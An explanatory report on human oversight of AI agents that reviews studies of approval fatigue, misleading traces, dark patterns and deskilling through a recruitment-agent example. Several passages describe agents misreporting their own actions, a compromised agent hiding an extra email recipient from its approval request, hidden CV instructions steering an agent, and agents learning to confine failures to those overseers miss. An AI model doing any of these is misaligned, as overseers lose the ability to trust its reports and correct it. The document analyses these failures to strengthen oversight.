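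The answer changes when the costs differ. If a wrongful rejection costs €10,000 and a closer look at a sound one costs €20, β is about 0.4 and the best *c* is negative. She should then stop 93% of wrongful rejections, which would mean also stopping more than a quarter of the sound ones. Few employers would tolerate that. An overseer who wants to be accurate and get along with her colleagues will drift towards approval, and the drift will feel reasonable because wrongful rejections are rare.

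### Loss of vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. People who oversee a reliable system gradually become less vigilant, because watching closely hardly ever reveals a problem. This matters most when a system that used to work well begins to fail.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated a malfunctioning AI. They had 48 physicians classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from the AI, and told them it had reached 96% accuracy in testing. Its advice was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it.

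The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some physicians answered before seeing the AI's advice, and their initial answers were about equally accurate throughout, so they had not become worse at hearing murmurs. They changed correct answers to incorrect ones to match the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

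Anchoring cannot fully explain this. If it did, physicians who had committed to an answer beforehand should have resisted better, but in the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians began doubting themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the system did.

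Over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and the experiment lasted only 40 cases. A real fault would probably be subtler than a decline to zero, and harder to notice. The physicians also made the AI's results worse when it was working well, because they rejected some correct advice. They scored 81% in the block where following its advice every time would have scored 90%.

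### Approval fatigue and time pressure

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval requests as their number grows. Unlike automation bias, it does not require trust in the agent. A tired recruiter may think the agent is mediocre and still click "approve" to make the request go away.

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, shows that being careful in general offers little protection against careless approvals. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Heavy users are likely both to hear of more incidents and to face more requests, so this does not show that knowing about incidents makes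 people careless. The survey also relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general.

Approval depends on more than the number of requests. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules received fewer approval requests than those asked to approve every action, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, against 40% in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions came up for approval. Setting rules may have made people feel already protected, but the experiment did not test this.

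There is less evidence on time pressure in agent oversight, because the participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* who mentioned it were only describing their own habits. The theory predicts that if each minute of review gives the recruiter an independent piece of evidence, d′ grows with the square root of review time. Halving a three-minute review would cut her d′ from 2.12 to 1.50, and if she still stopped 10% of sound rejections, her hit rate would fall from 80% to 59%. The real loss could be smaller, because the first minute of review is probably more useful than the third, or larger if she skips opening the scanned documents.

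### Anthropic's comparison of manual and automated approval

The largest experiment on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which wanted to eliminate most approvals in Claude Code, an agent it sells that writes and runs software. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve many of its actions one by one. An automated reviewer now makes these decisions by default for individual and team subscribers, permitting most actions and blocking those that look dangerous.

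Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with data from a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research firm. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, and approval did not run anything harmful.

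The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer did equally well at any point in a session.

Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Of the 116 commands that got past the automated reviewer, the testers caught about 5%, less than half their overall rate. On these figures, having testers check the commands that the automated reviewer allowed would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

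These numbers are striking, but they are all hit rates. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automated reviewer in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The automated reviewer clearly does not block everything, since companies use it for daily work, but its 89% would be more informative if Anthropic also reported the share of harmless commands it blocked.

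Without F, we also can't tell why the testers did so badly. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, their d′ was about 0.8, and they could barely tell a dangerous command from a routine one. If they refused only 0.1%, their d′ was about 2.0, nearly as high as the recruiter's in the example above. In that case they could tell the two kinds of command apart much better but approved almost everything anyway. Better information on the screen would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

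The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue well. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's position in the session was randomized. Testers who had answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because flagged sessions are not typical.

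Anthropic had commercial reasons, beyond safety, for the product decision it was justifying. The same announcement promotes longer unattended runs and says that business customers who use the automated reviewer ship about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, but only a weak reason to think that the testers caught most of the dangerous commands, because the gap is too large for modest flaws in the test's design to explain.

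### Does the result apply to trained overseers?

The testers were users rather than overseers, and the approval requests interrupted their coding. A trained overseer of high-risk work should catch a larger share of faults because finding them is her job, she knows roughly what they look like, and she may be held accountable for those she misses.

Medicine gives a rough idea of how much. Screening radiologists are trained specialists who look for rare faults all day. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, they miss up to 30% of cancers, so they catch at least 70%, several times what Anthropic's testers managed. But when the screen showed wrong advice, even the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment got only 45.5% right. A company that hasn't measured how well its trained recruiters do should therefore probably estimate a rate between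 13.6% and 80%.

Her task is harder than the testers' in one respect, because even a careful reading of the request won't show her that a rejection is based on an unreadable scan. The command the testers faced was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it.

Even a review that catches few errors can be worth its cost when the possible loss is large. With the earlier figures of a 0.5% chance of a €10,000 loss, a €2 review of a rejection prevents €6.80 in losses on average if the recruiter catches 13.6% of wrongful rejections. If she catches only 5%, it prevents €2.50, slightly more than it costs. The company might therefore decide to keep the review, but applicants would still suffer nearly all of the wrongful rejections, and telling them that a person had checked would be misleading.

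Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers depend on). This advice makes sense if people review requests more carefully when they know that the stakes are high and requests are few. The experiment did not test this, because its participants had nothing to lose and many requests to answer.

### What a high approval rate proves

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and it takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. It concedes in the same passage that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same ambiguity affects the rejection rates that IMDA advises companies to track. In terms of H and F:

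approval rate = 1 − [*p* × H + (1 − *p*) × F]

Here is what four different recruiters would do with the same 1,000 rejections, five of them wrongful:

| Recruiter | Wrongful rejections stopped | Sound rejections stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 80% of wrongful and 10% of sound ones | 4 | about 100 | 90% |
| Equally sensitive, but readier to approve | 2 | about 10 | 99% |
| Never makes a mistake | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
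| Stops five at random without reading | almost certainly 0 | 5 | 99.5% |

The perfect recruiter and the one who reads nothing have the same approval rate. The recruiter with the lowest rate does a decent job, but a manager who saw only that rate might think she was obstructive. To tell the recruiters apart, the company needs some cases where it already knows the right answer. Anthropic's swapped command was one such case. It was a planted test error, a fault that someone inserts into an overseer's work to see whether she catches it. The 13.6% is therefore much better evidence of poor oversight than the 97%.

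Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, and Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans more closely than approval requests. They may well do so, because a plan is written in ordinary language, while many approval requests show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, which could contain any instructions. But users may also reject plans more often because plans are more often wrong, or because they want something slightly different and rejecting a plan takes little effort, so the rejected plans were not necessarily harmful.

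People can also object to an agent's actions without rejecting an approval request. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. A log of approval requests would contain almost no objections from such a user, and the interruptions would be in a different log.

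## What the overseer is shown and how it can mislead

The recruiter can judge only what appears on her screen, and the true reason for a rejection can be lost at several points before it gets there.

### From the action to the screen

Take the applicant whose scanned forklift certificate the agent cannot read:

1. The agent calls a tool that extracts text from documents. The tool returns nothing, and the software logs the call and the empty result.
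2. The agent writes in its note: "No forklift certificate provided."
3. At the end of the batch it writes a summary: "38 applicants rejected for lack of a required certificate."
4. The approval screen shows the applicant's name, the words "requirements not met" and a button.

Only the log from step 1 shows that the file exists and that the agent couldn't read it. Step 2 turned that failure into a claim about the applicant, and the later steps repeat the claim accurately. The recruiter could open the log, but she would need a reason to be suspicious.

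Most agent products show people a trace, a record of the agent's plans, stated reasons and actions. A full trace for 400 applicants is far too long to read, but a summary leaves out the details that reveal errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that the screen may also not show all the reasoning the model produced.

### How well people find errors in traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well traces work. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent mentioned earlier. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

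In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and used an estimate, which only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

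The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which also counts against the flowchart. A process such as "Open the CV, check the certificates, compare with the requirements" looks reasonable whether or not the agent could read the certificates.

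For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants who found an error found it faster with the new display, but overall accuracy hardly changed. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgement than with the old display.

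### What the effect sizes mean

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that it is possible to compare results measured in different units:

*g* = J × (new average − old average) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

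Participants who caught an error took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. The 41-second difference is about two thirds of the standard deviation, and after the correction *g* is −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the times with the new display were shorter than the old display's average.

For accuracy, *g* was only 0.18. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The reported figures also imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, a hit rate of 54%. The whole gain came from avoiding two false alarms, which were correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display.

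Confidence after a missed error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85). This is worrying because an overseer who feels sure is less likely to open the original document or ask a colleague.

With only 12 participants, all of these numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −1.5 to 0.1 for the time saved, so there may have been no saving. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which covers both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the study doesn't show that better displays are useless. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. The results for time and confidence also compare only the errors that people caught or missed, and several of those judgements came from the same person. The study does show that a display can feel clearer and save time without helping people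 catch more errors, so a company should not choose a display just because its recruiters like it.

A larger experiment found the same mismatch between confidence and results. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. All were warned in the instructions that the automatic tests covered only basic functions. In some tasks, the agent's code passed these tests but contained a defect. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

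The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they succeeded, though some of that time probably went into repairing the defect after they found it. A recruiter whose screen shows "all checks passed" is in a similar position, because she can see that the agent passed some checks but can't see which checks nobody ran.

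### Why an agent's account differs from what it did

An agent's model writes the final report rather than copying it from the log. The model has read the results of its tool calls, so the report usually matches what happened, but the model may misread a result, lose track of one step among hundreds, or describe its plan as if it had carried it out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) therefore treats the plan, the report and the log as three separate records. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the log lists the tool calls it executed.

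A report can be false without being intended to deceive. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process behind its answer, even when the model has no incentive to mislead. It also describes a subtler problem in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Such a report would give the reader the wrong impression even if every number in it were correct.

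Users sometimes receive false reports from agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected user accounts of agents going wrong, and in 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented its own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where the agent departed from what the developer wanted. False reports can also come from a subagent, a second agent to which the first hands part of the work. The same paper quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

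Neither percentage measures how often agents misreport, because both are shares of known problems, not of all tasks. There could be many more false reports than users notice. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the analysis of 20,574 sessions identified reporting errors from developers' corrections and objections, so it would have missed any false report that the developer believed.

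*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports* also notes that a report can be wrong even when the task succeeds. Suppose the recruitment agent rightly rejects an applicant but claims to have checked an earlier application that it never opened. The recruiter finds the decision sound and learns to trust a check that doesn't happen, though the right decision on the next applicant may depend on that check.

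### The raw record and a list of what is missing

The overseer therefore needs a record that the agent did not write. The software that executes the tool calls can log each one with its exact parameters and result. The recruiter will not read 2,400 entries, but other software can compare them with the agent's report and show her the differences. If the agent reports 390 rejections but the log contains 388 emails, she should see that discrepancy first.

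A log can also mislead, because it records what a tool returned, which may no longer be true. A database may confirm a change that another program reverses a minute later. The 20,574-session analysis recommends tying an agent's status reports to the record of commands, a comparison of files before and after, and a check of the current state. For the shopping cart, checking the current state would have meant counting the items in it.

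None of this reveals what the agent failed to do or took for granted, which is why the list of requirements and assumptions is useful. In the third Microsoft and University of Washington study, each requirement had one of three marks: met, unknown or contradicted. For the applicant with the scanned certificate, the list might read:

| Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of warehouse experience | Met | CV, page 1 |
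| Forklift certificate | Unknown | File present, no readable text |
| Earlier applications | Unknown | Agent did not search |
| Assumption: unreadable documents count as missing | Needs a decision | Affects 38 applicants |

With "unknown" as a separate status, the recruiter can no longer mistake the agent's failure to read the file for a fact about the applicant. The last row also lets the recruiter correct 38 files with one decision.

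But this works only if the statuses are right. In the study, the researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. They suggest that those ticks may have added to the false confidence. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an agent that acts should not also control the evidence about its action. If it writes software, writes the tests for it and certifies the results, the organisation has only the agent's word in a more convincing form. The company should therefore have separate software fill in the list from the logs and documents where it can, and leave the rest marked "unknown".

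### Websites that mislead the agent and the overseer

So far nobody has tried to deceive the recruiter, but agents also work on websites that use dark patterns, which are design tricks that get visitors to act against their own interests. A job board might, for example, have a pre-ticked box that lets it share applicants' data with its partners. An agent that posts the vacancy there may leave the box ticked and report only that the advertisement is online.

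*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of dark pattern, each on a mock website for shopping, social media or video. The researchers first ran six agents alone. The agents built on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 each avoided ten of the 16. OpenAI's Operator, the most careful agent, avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The agents often avoided a trick by luck, for instance by picking the first suitable product. When they noticed a trick, they sometimes ignored it because dealing with it would have taken an extra step.

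Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator in the other eight by watching recordings of its work. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or stop the task. Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided 72% of the tricks alone and 85% as supervisors. They did better as supervisors on ten patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. The percentages for each pattern are based on only 10 to 12 people per condition.

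Operator deserves much of the credit for that improvement, because it had already avoided 11 of the patterns without any help. The supervisors did worst on exactly the five where Operator, when it worked alone, had left the decision to a person:

| Dark pattern | People alone avoided it | People supervising Operator avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
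| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

Supervision still helped with most of these tricks, mainly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. People could therefore avoid a trick without recognising it.

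Supervision also narrowed people's attention to what the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product it had chosen and overlooked manipulation elsewhere on the page. One said that after the agent's click, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of those they did alone. That difference could be due to chance, so the interviews are better evidence. The layout added to the problem because people had to switch between the agent's written plan and its live actions. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess the reasons for the agent's actions.

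The agents in this study are now several generations old, and current ones may fall for different tricks, but there is little sign that the problem has gone away. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a later test, found every agent it tried highly susceptible. In *SEAM* (2026), agents faced tasks where something on the screen made the requested action unsafe. One model, working without a separate reasoning step, took the harmful action in 77.6% of cases. The rate fell to 55.5% with a general instruction to look out for anything unsafe, and to 7.4% when the user named the danger. The company should therefore tell its agent to untick every box about data sharing, rather than just telling it to be careful. For the same reason, the recruiter's screen should list the settings that the agent accepted on her behalf.

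### When a stranger's words come from the agent

The applicant who hides an instruction in his CV is trying to influence the agent, but he also changes what the recruiter sees. In its note to her, the agent calls him outstanding, in the same style and layout as its honest notes about the other applicants. She would have doubted that claim in a CV, but in the note it looks like the company's own assessment.

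The agent that followed the instruction also writes the reasons she is given, so the instruction can affect those too. Dykstra warns that an attacker can shape what a summary includes or omits, and that fluent writing makes missing evidence easy to overlook. A more detailed explanation from the same agent therefore does not protect her.

The display should instead show where each statement comes from. It can put text from the CV in a box labeled as the applicant's words, put the agent's assessment in another box labeled as unverified, and keep both separate from facts that the company's software has established. It should also reveal text that the agent can read but a person cannot see, such as white text on a white page. This text would then appear in the box with the applicant's words, where the recruiter might question it.

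### The Bybit theft

A theft at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows what can happen when the display itself is false, although no AI agent was involved. In February 2025, a transfer between the company's own accounts needed approval from several employees. Their screens showed the routine transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave attackers control of one of the accounts, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

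Investigators hired by Bybit traced the false display to altered code on the website of Safe, which supplied the software for approving transfers. The employees also had separate signing devices, but these did not show the transaction in a form that was easy to check.

Requiring several people to approve did not help, because they all relied on the same false display. Likewise, a second recruiter who reads the same summary from the agent adds little protection. She would add more if she saw the CV and the outgoing email through a program the agent cannot change.

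### Tying approval to the exact action

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval that protects against a compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that then runs. European payment rules already work similarly. As the paper describes them, the payer has to see the amount and the recipient, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

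Many agent products don show the overseer the exact action they are asking to take. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists several, including ChatGPT Actions, that ask for approval of a tool in general rather than the literal command. An overseer who gives an agent permission to "use email" can't tell from the request what it will send or to whom. Kodathala and colleagues also examined software frameworks for building agents and found that in four of the eight where they could test this, the action could be changed after approval.

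Their own design puts a separate program, a gateway, between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent requests an action. The gateway converts the request into a standard form that contains every parameter, such as all recipients of an email and its full text.
2. The gateway builds the approval display from that form. The agent's explanation appears only in a closed box marked as untrusted.
3. The person approves on her phone, which signs a digital fingerprint of the form. Any change to the form would produce a different fingerprint.
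4. The gateway executes the stored form. If the agent sends different parameters after approval, nothing runs. Each approval expires after a set time and works only once.

In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outsider and left this out of its description. Kodathala and colleagues showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's display, which named both recipients.

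With the gateway's display, the models caught 98% of all attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment shows that the display contained the necessary information but not that a tired recruiter would read it. In a simulation of an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the gateway's display. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

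The recruitment company can't remove the explanation, because the recruiter has to check the reason for a rejection. It could show her the certificate first and the agent's reason afterwards. She also needs to see the certificate because the gateway can display a rejection email accurately even when the rejection is wrong. The gateway also wouldn't help against someone who steals her account, sends her more requests than she can review or alters the logs. Preventing those attacks requires securing the whole oversight system.

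An approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. Dykstra proposes recording the assumptions each approval depends on and testing how quickly the system detects that one no longer holds. Suppose the recruiter approves a rejection email on Monday, to be sent on Tuesday, and the applicant uploads a readable certificate in between. The email has not changed, so its fingerprint still matches and the gateway would send it. To prevent this, the company would have to include the applicant's documents in what the recruiter approves, so that a new file cancels the approval and returns the case to her.

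## Keeping overseers alert, skilled and independent

Even with an accurate screen and enough time, the recruiter has to know what a good application looks like. She learned that by reading thousands of them, but she no longer gets that practice because the agent reads them instead.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied how people run industrial processes, described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". When designers automate most of a job, they leave operators with the tasks they could not automate and add the tiring task of watching the machine. Operators no longer do the routine work that kept their skills fresh, yet they must take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than before, because they have to be ready for rare but crucial interventions.

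Before the company had an agent, the recruiter might have read a dozen foreign forklift certificates for each vacancy. Two years later, she sees one only when the agent flags it, and she has to judge it from memory. A colleague who has joined since may never have learned to judge one.

### Do professionals lose skill when they use AI?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. In an observational study in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

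AI may not have caused the whole decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382 (quoted in Science Media Centre, 2025). A heavier workload may also have contributed to the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

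| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

But the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so their normal improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

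The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The recruiter's situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors because she keeps working with the agent. She may also be worse off than they are, since a doctor with AI still performs the whole examination, while the agent takes over most of her reading. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry for her, but the company cannot tell from either study how large the loss would be.

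In two experiments with the general public, people who had used AI help did worse without it later in the same session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the last three problems and gave up more readily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often. Neither experiment tested whether professionals lose skills they have had for years.

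### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." Because the overseer can't read everything an agent produces, she takes shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. These shortcuts usually work because the agent is usually right. She therefore has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, loses track of what the agent is doing, and is least prepared when something unusual happens.

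The claim about attention is well supported, for example by the physicians who followed a failing AI and the testers who approved dangerous commands. The claim about lasting loss of ability has weaker support, which includes developers' accounts of their own work and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of this evidence is about people who use AI to do a task rather than people whose job is to oversee an agent.

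Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. Suppose the agent writes "I could not read the certificate" in one note, and the recruiter opens the file and sends the case back. In another note it writes "No forklift certificate provided", and she approves within seconds. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour the second kind of note. Without anyone intending it, the next version of the agent will then give her even less reason to open the file.

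An agent trained on people's approvals may also learn which failures they tend to miss and limit its own failures to those. Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential" and do not measure it in a deployed agent. They suggest checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality before training on them. The recruitment company can't do this itself if it buys the agent, but it can ask the supplier whether its recruiters' approvals are used for training.

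### Objections to the argument

People might adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues counter that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while they keep track of a plan that is still running. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is persuasive that overseeing an agent takes more work, but it doesn't show that people learn nothing. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which may be a form of adaptation.

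Mitchell and colleagues think better tools and more transparency would solve only part of the problem. They note that people rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a system more just because it offers one. No display can make up for an exhausting shift or an overseer who doesn't know the work. The experiment in which a clearer display raised confidence but hardly changed accuracy supports their view.

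Others expect better-aligned agents, which more reliably do what people want, to need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that no agent will satisfy all users because their needs can conflict. If developers align agents by training them on the ratings of inattentive people, the alignment also depends on the same human attention it is supposed to make less necessary.

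The objection still has some force. With the earlier figures, reviewing rejections stops being worthwhile once fewer than one in 3,000 is wrongful, and an agent might eventually reach that rate. But the company would need good evidence that it had, and approvals from people who no longer read the rejections don't provide it.

### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation, attention and interface design and add a few of their own. Applied to the recruitment company, their six groups look like this:

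| Group | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Friction | Have the recruiter record her own view first, or say what her approval assumes |
| Choice of decisions | Reserve her attention for actions that need judgement, and group related ones |
| Monitoring of oversight | Track review times and overrides, plant test errors, audit past decisions |
| Training | Have her screen some applications unaided, and teach her to notice her own fatigue |
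| Workload | Schedule breaks, rotate tasks, divide long work into shifts |
| Roles | Choose overseers who know the work and gain nothing from approval |

The paper argues for using several remedies together. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and separate roles can work even when the overseer's judgement is already slipping, whereas a prompt to reflect depends on her taking it seriously. The paper does not test these measures, so the evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

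### Making people think before they approve

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people follow bad advice less often when software makes them pause. In the study, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly three quarters of the time. With the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. With the three "forcing" designs, they first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the design.

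When the AI was wrong, people with the ordinary designs chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with the forcing designs. The share who chose the right ingredient was 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing people to pause recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

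Over all questions, however, accuracy was about the same, at 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs, so people using the forcing designs must have given fewer correct answers when the AI was right. The forcing designs could still be worth using in recruitment, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay.

The people who resisted wrong advice best also tended to like and trust the system less. On a five-point scale, average willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with the ordinary ones, a small difference that could be due to chance. People did find the forcing designs more complex. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction could still remove the forcing designs, even though they protect its applicants.

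The case for having overseers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this design and the other two forcing designs. In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians who answered first were less accurate than the others when the AI failed.

The evidence for prompts that ask people to reason about an agent's plan is weaker still. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI-written plans and drafts, three of which contained a deliberate mistake. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

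The paper concludes that the assumptions exercise worked best. People who did it missed significantly fewer mistakes than the group that considered changes, but not significantly fewer than the group with no exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the second comparison reversed, and their odds of a correct assessment were less than half those of the group with no exercise. These results give the company little reason to demand a written justification for every approval. Before showing the recruiter the agent's verdict, it could instead ask her one factual question that she has to open the scan to answer, such as whether the file contains a forklift certificate.

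### Practice, training and rest

Unaided practice is the obvious answer to Bainbridge's problem. For each vacancy, the recruiter could screen 20 of the 400 applications without seeing the agent's notes, which would take an hour at three minutes each. The company could compare her decisions with the agent's, although 20 cases are far too few to measure an error rate of 0.5%. This may also be too little practice to preserve her skill. Doctors in the Polish study still did some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway, though AI may not have been the cause.

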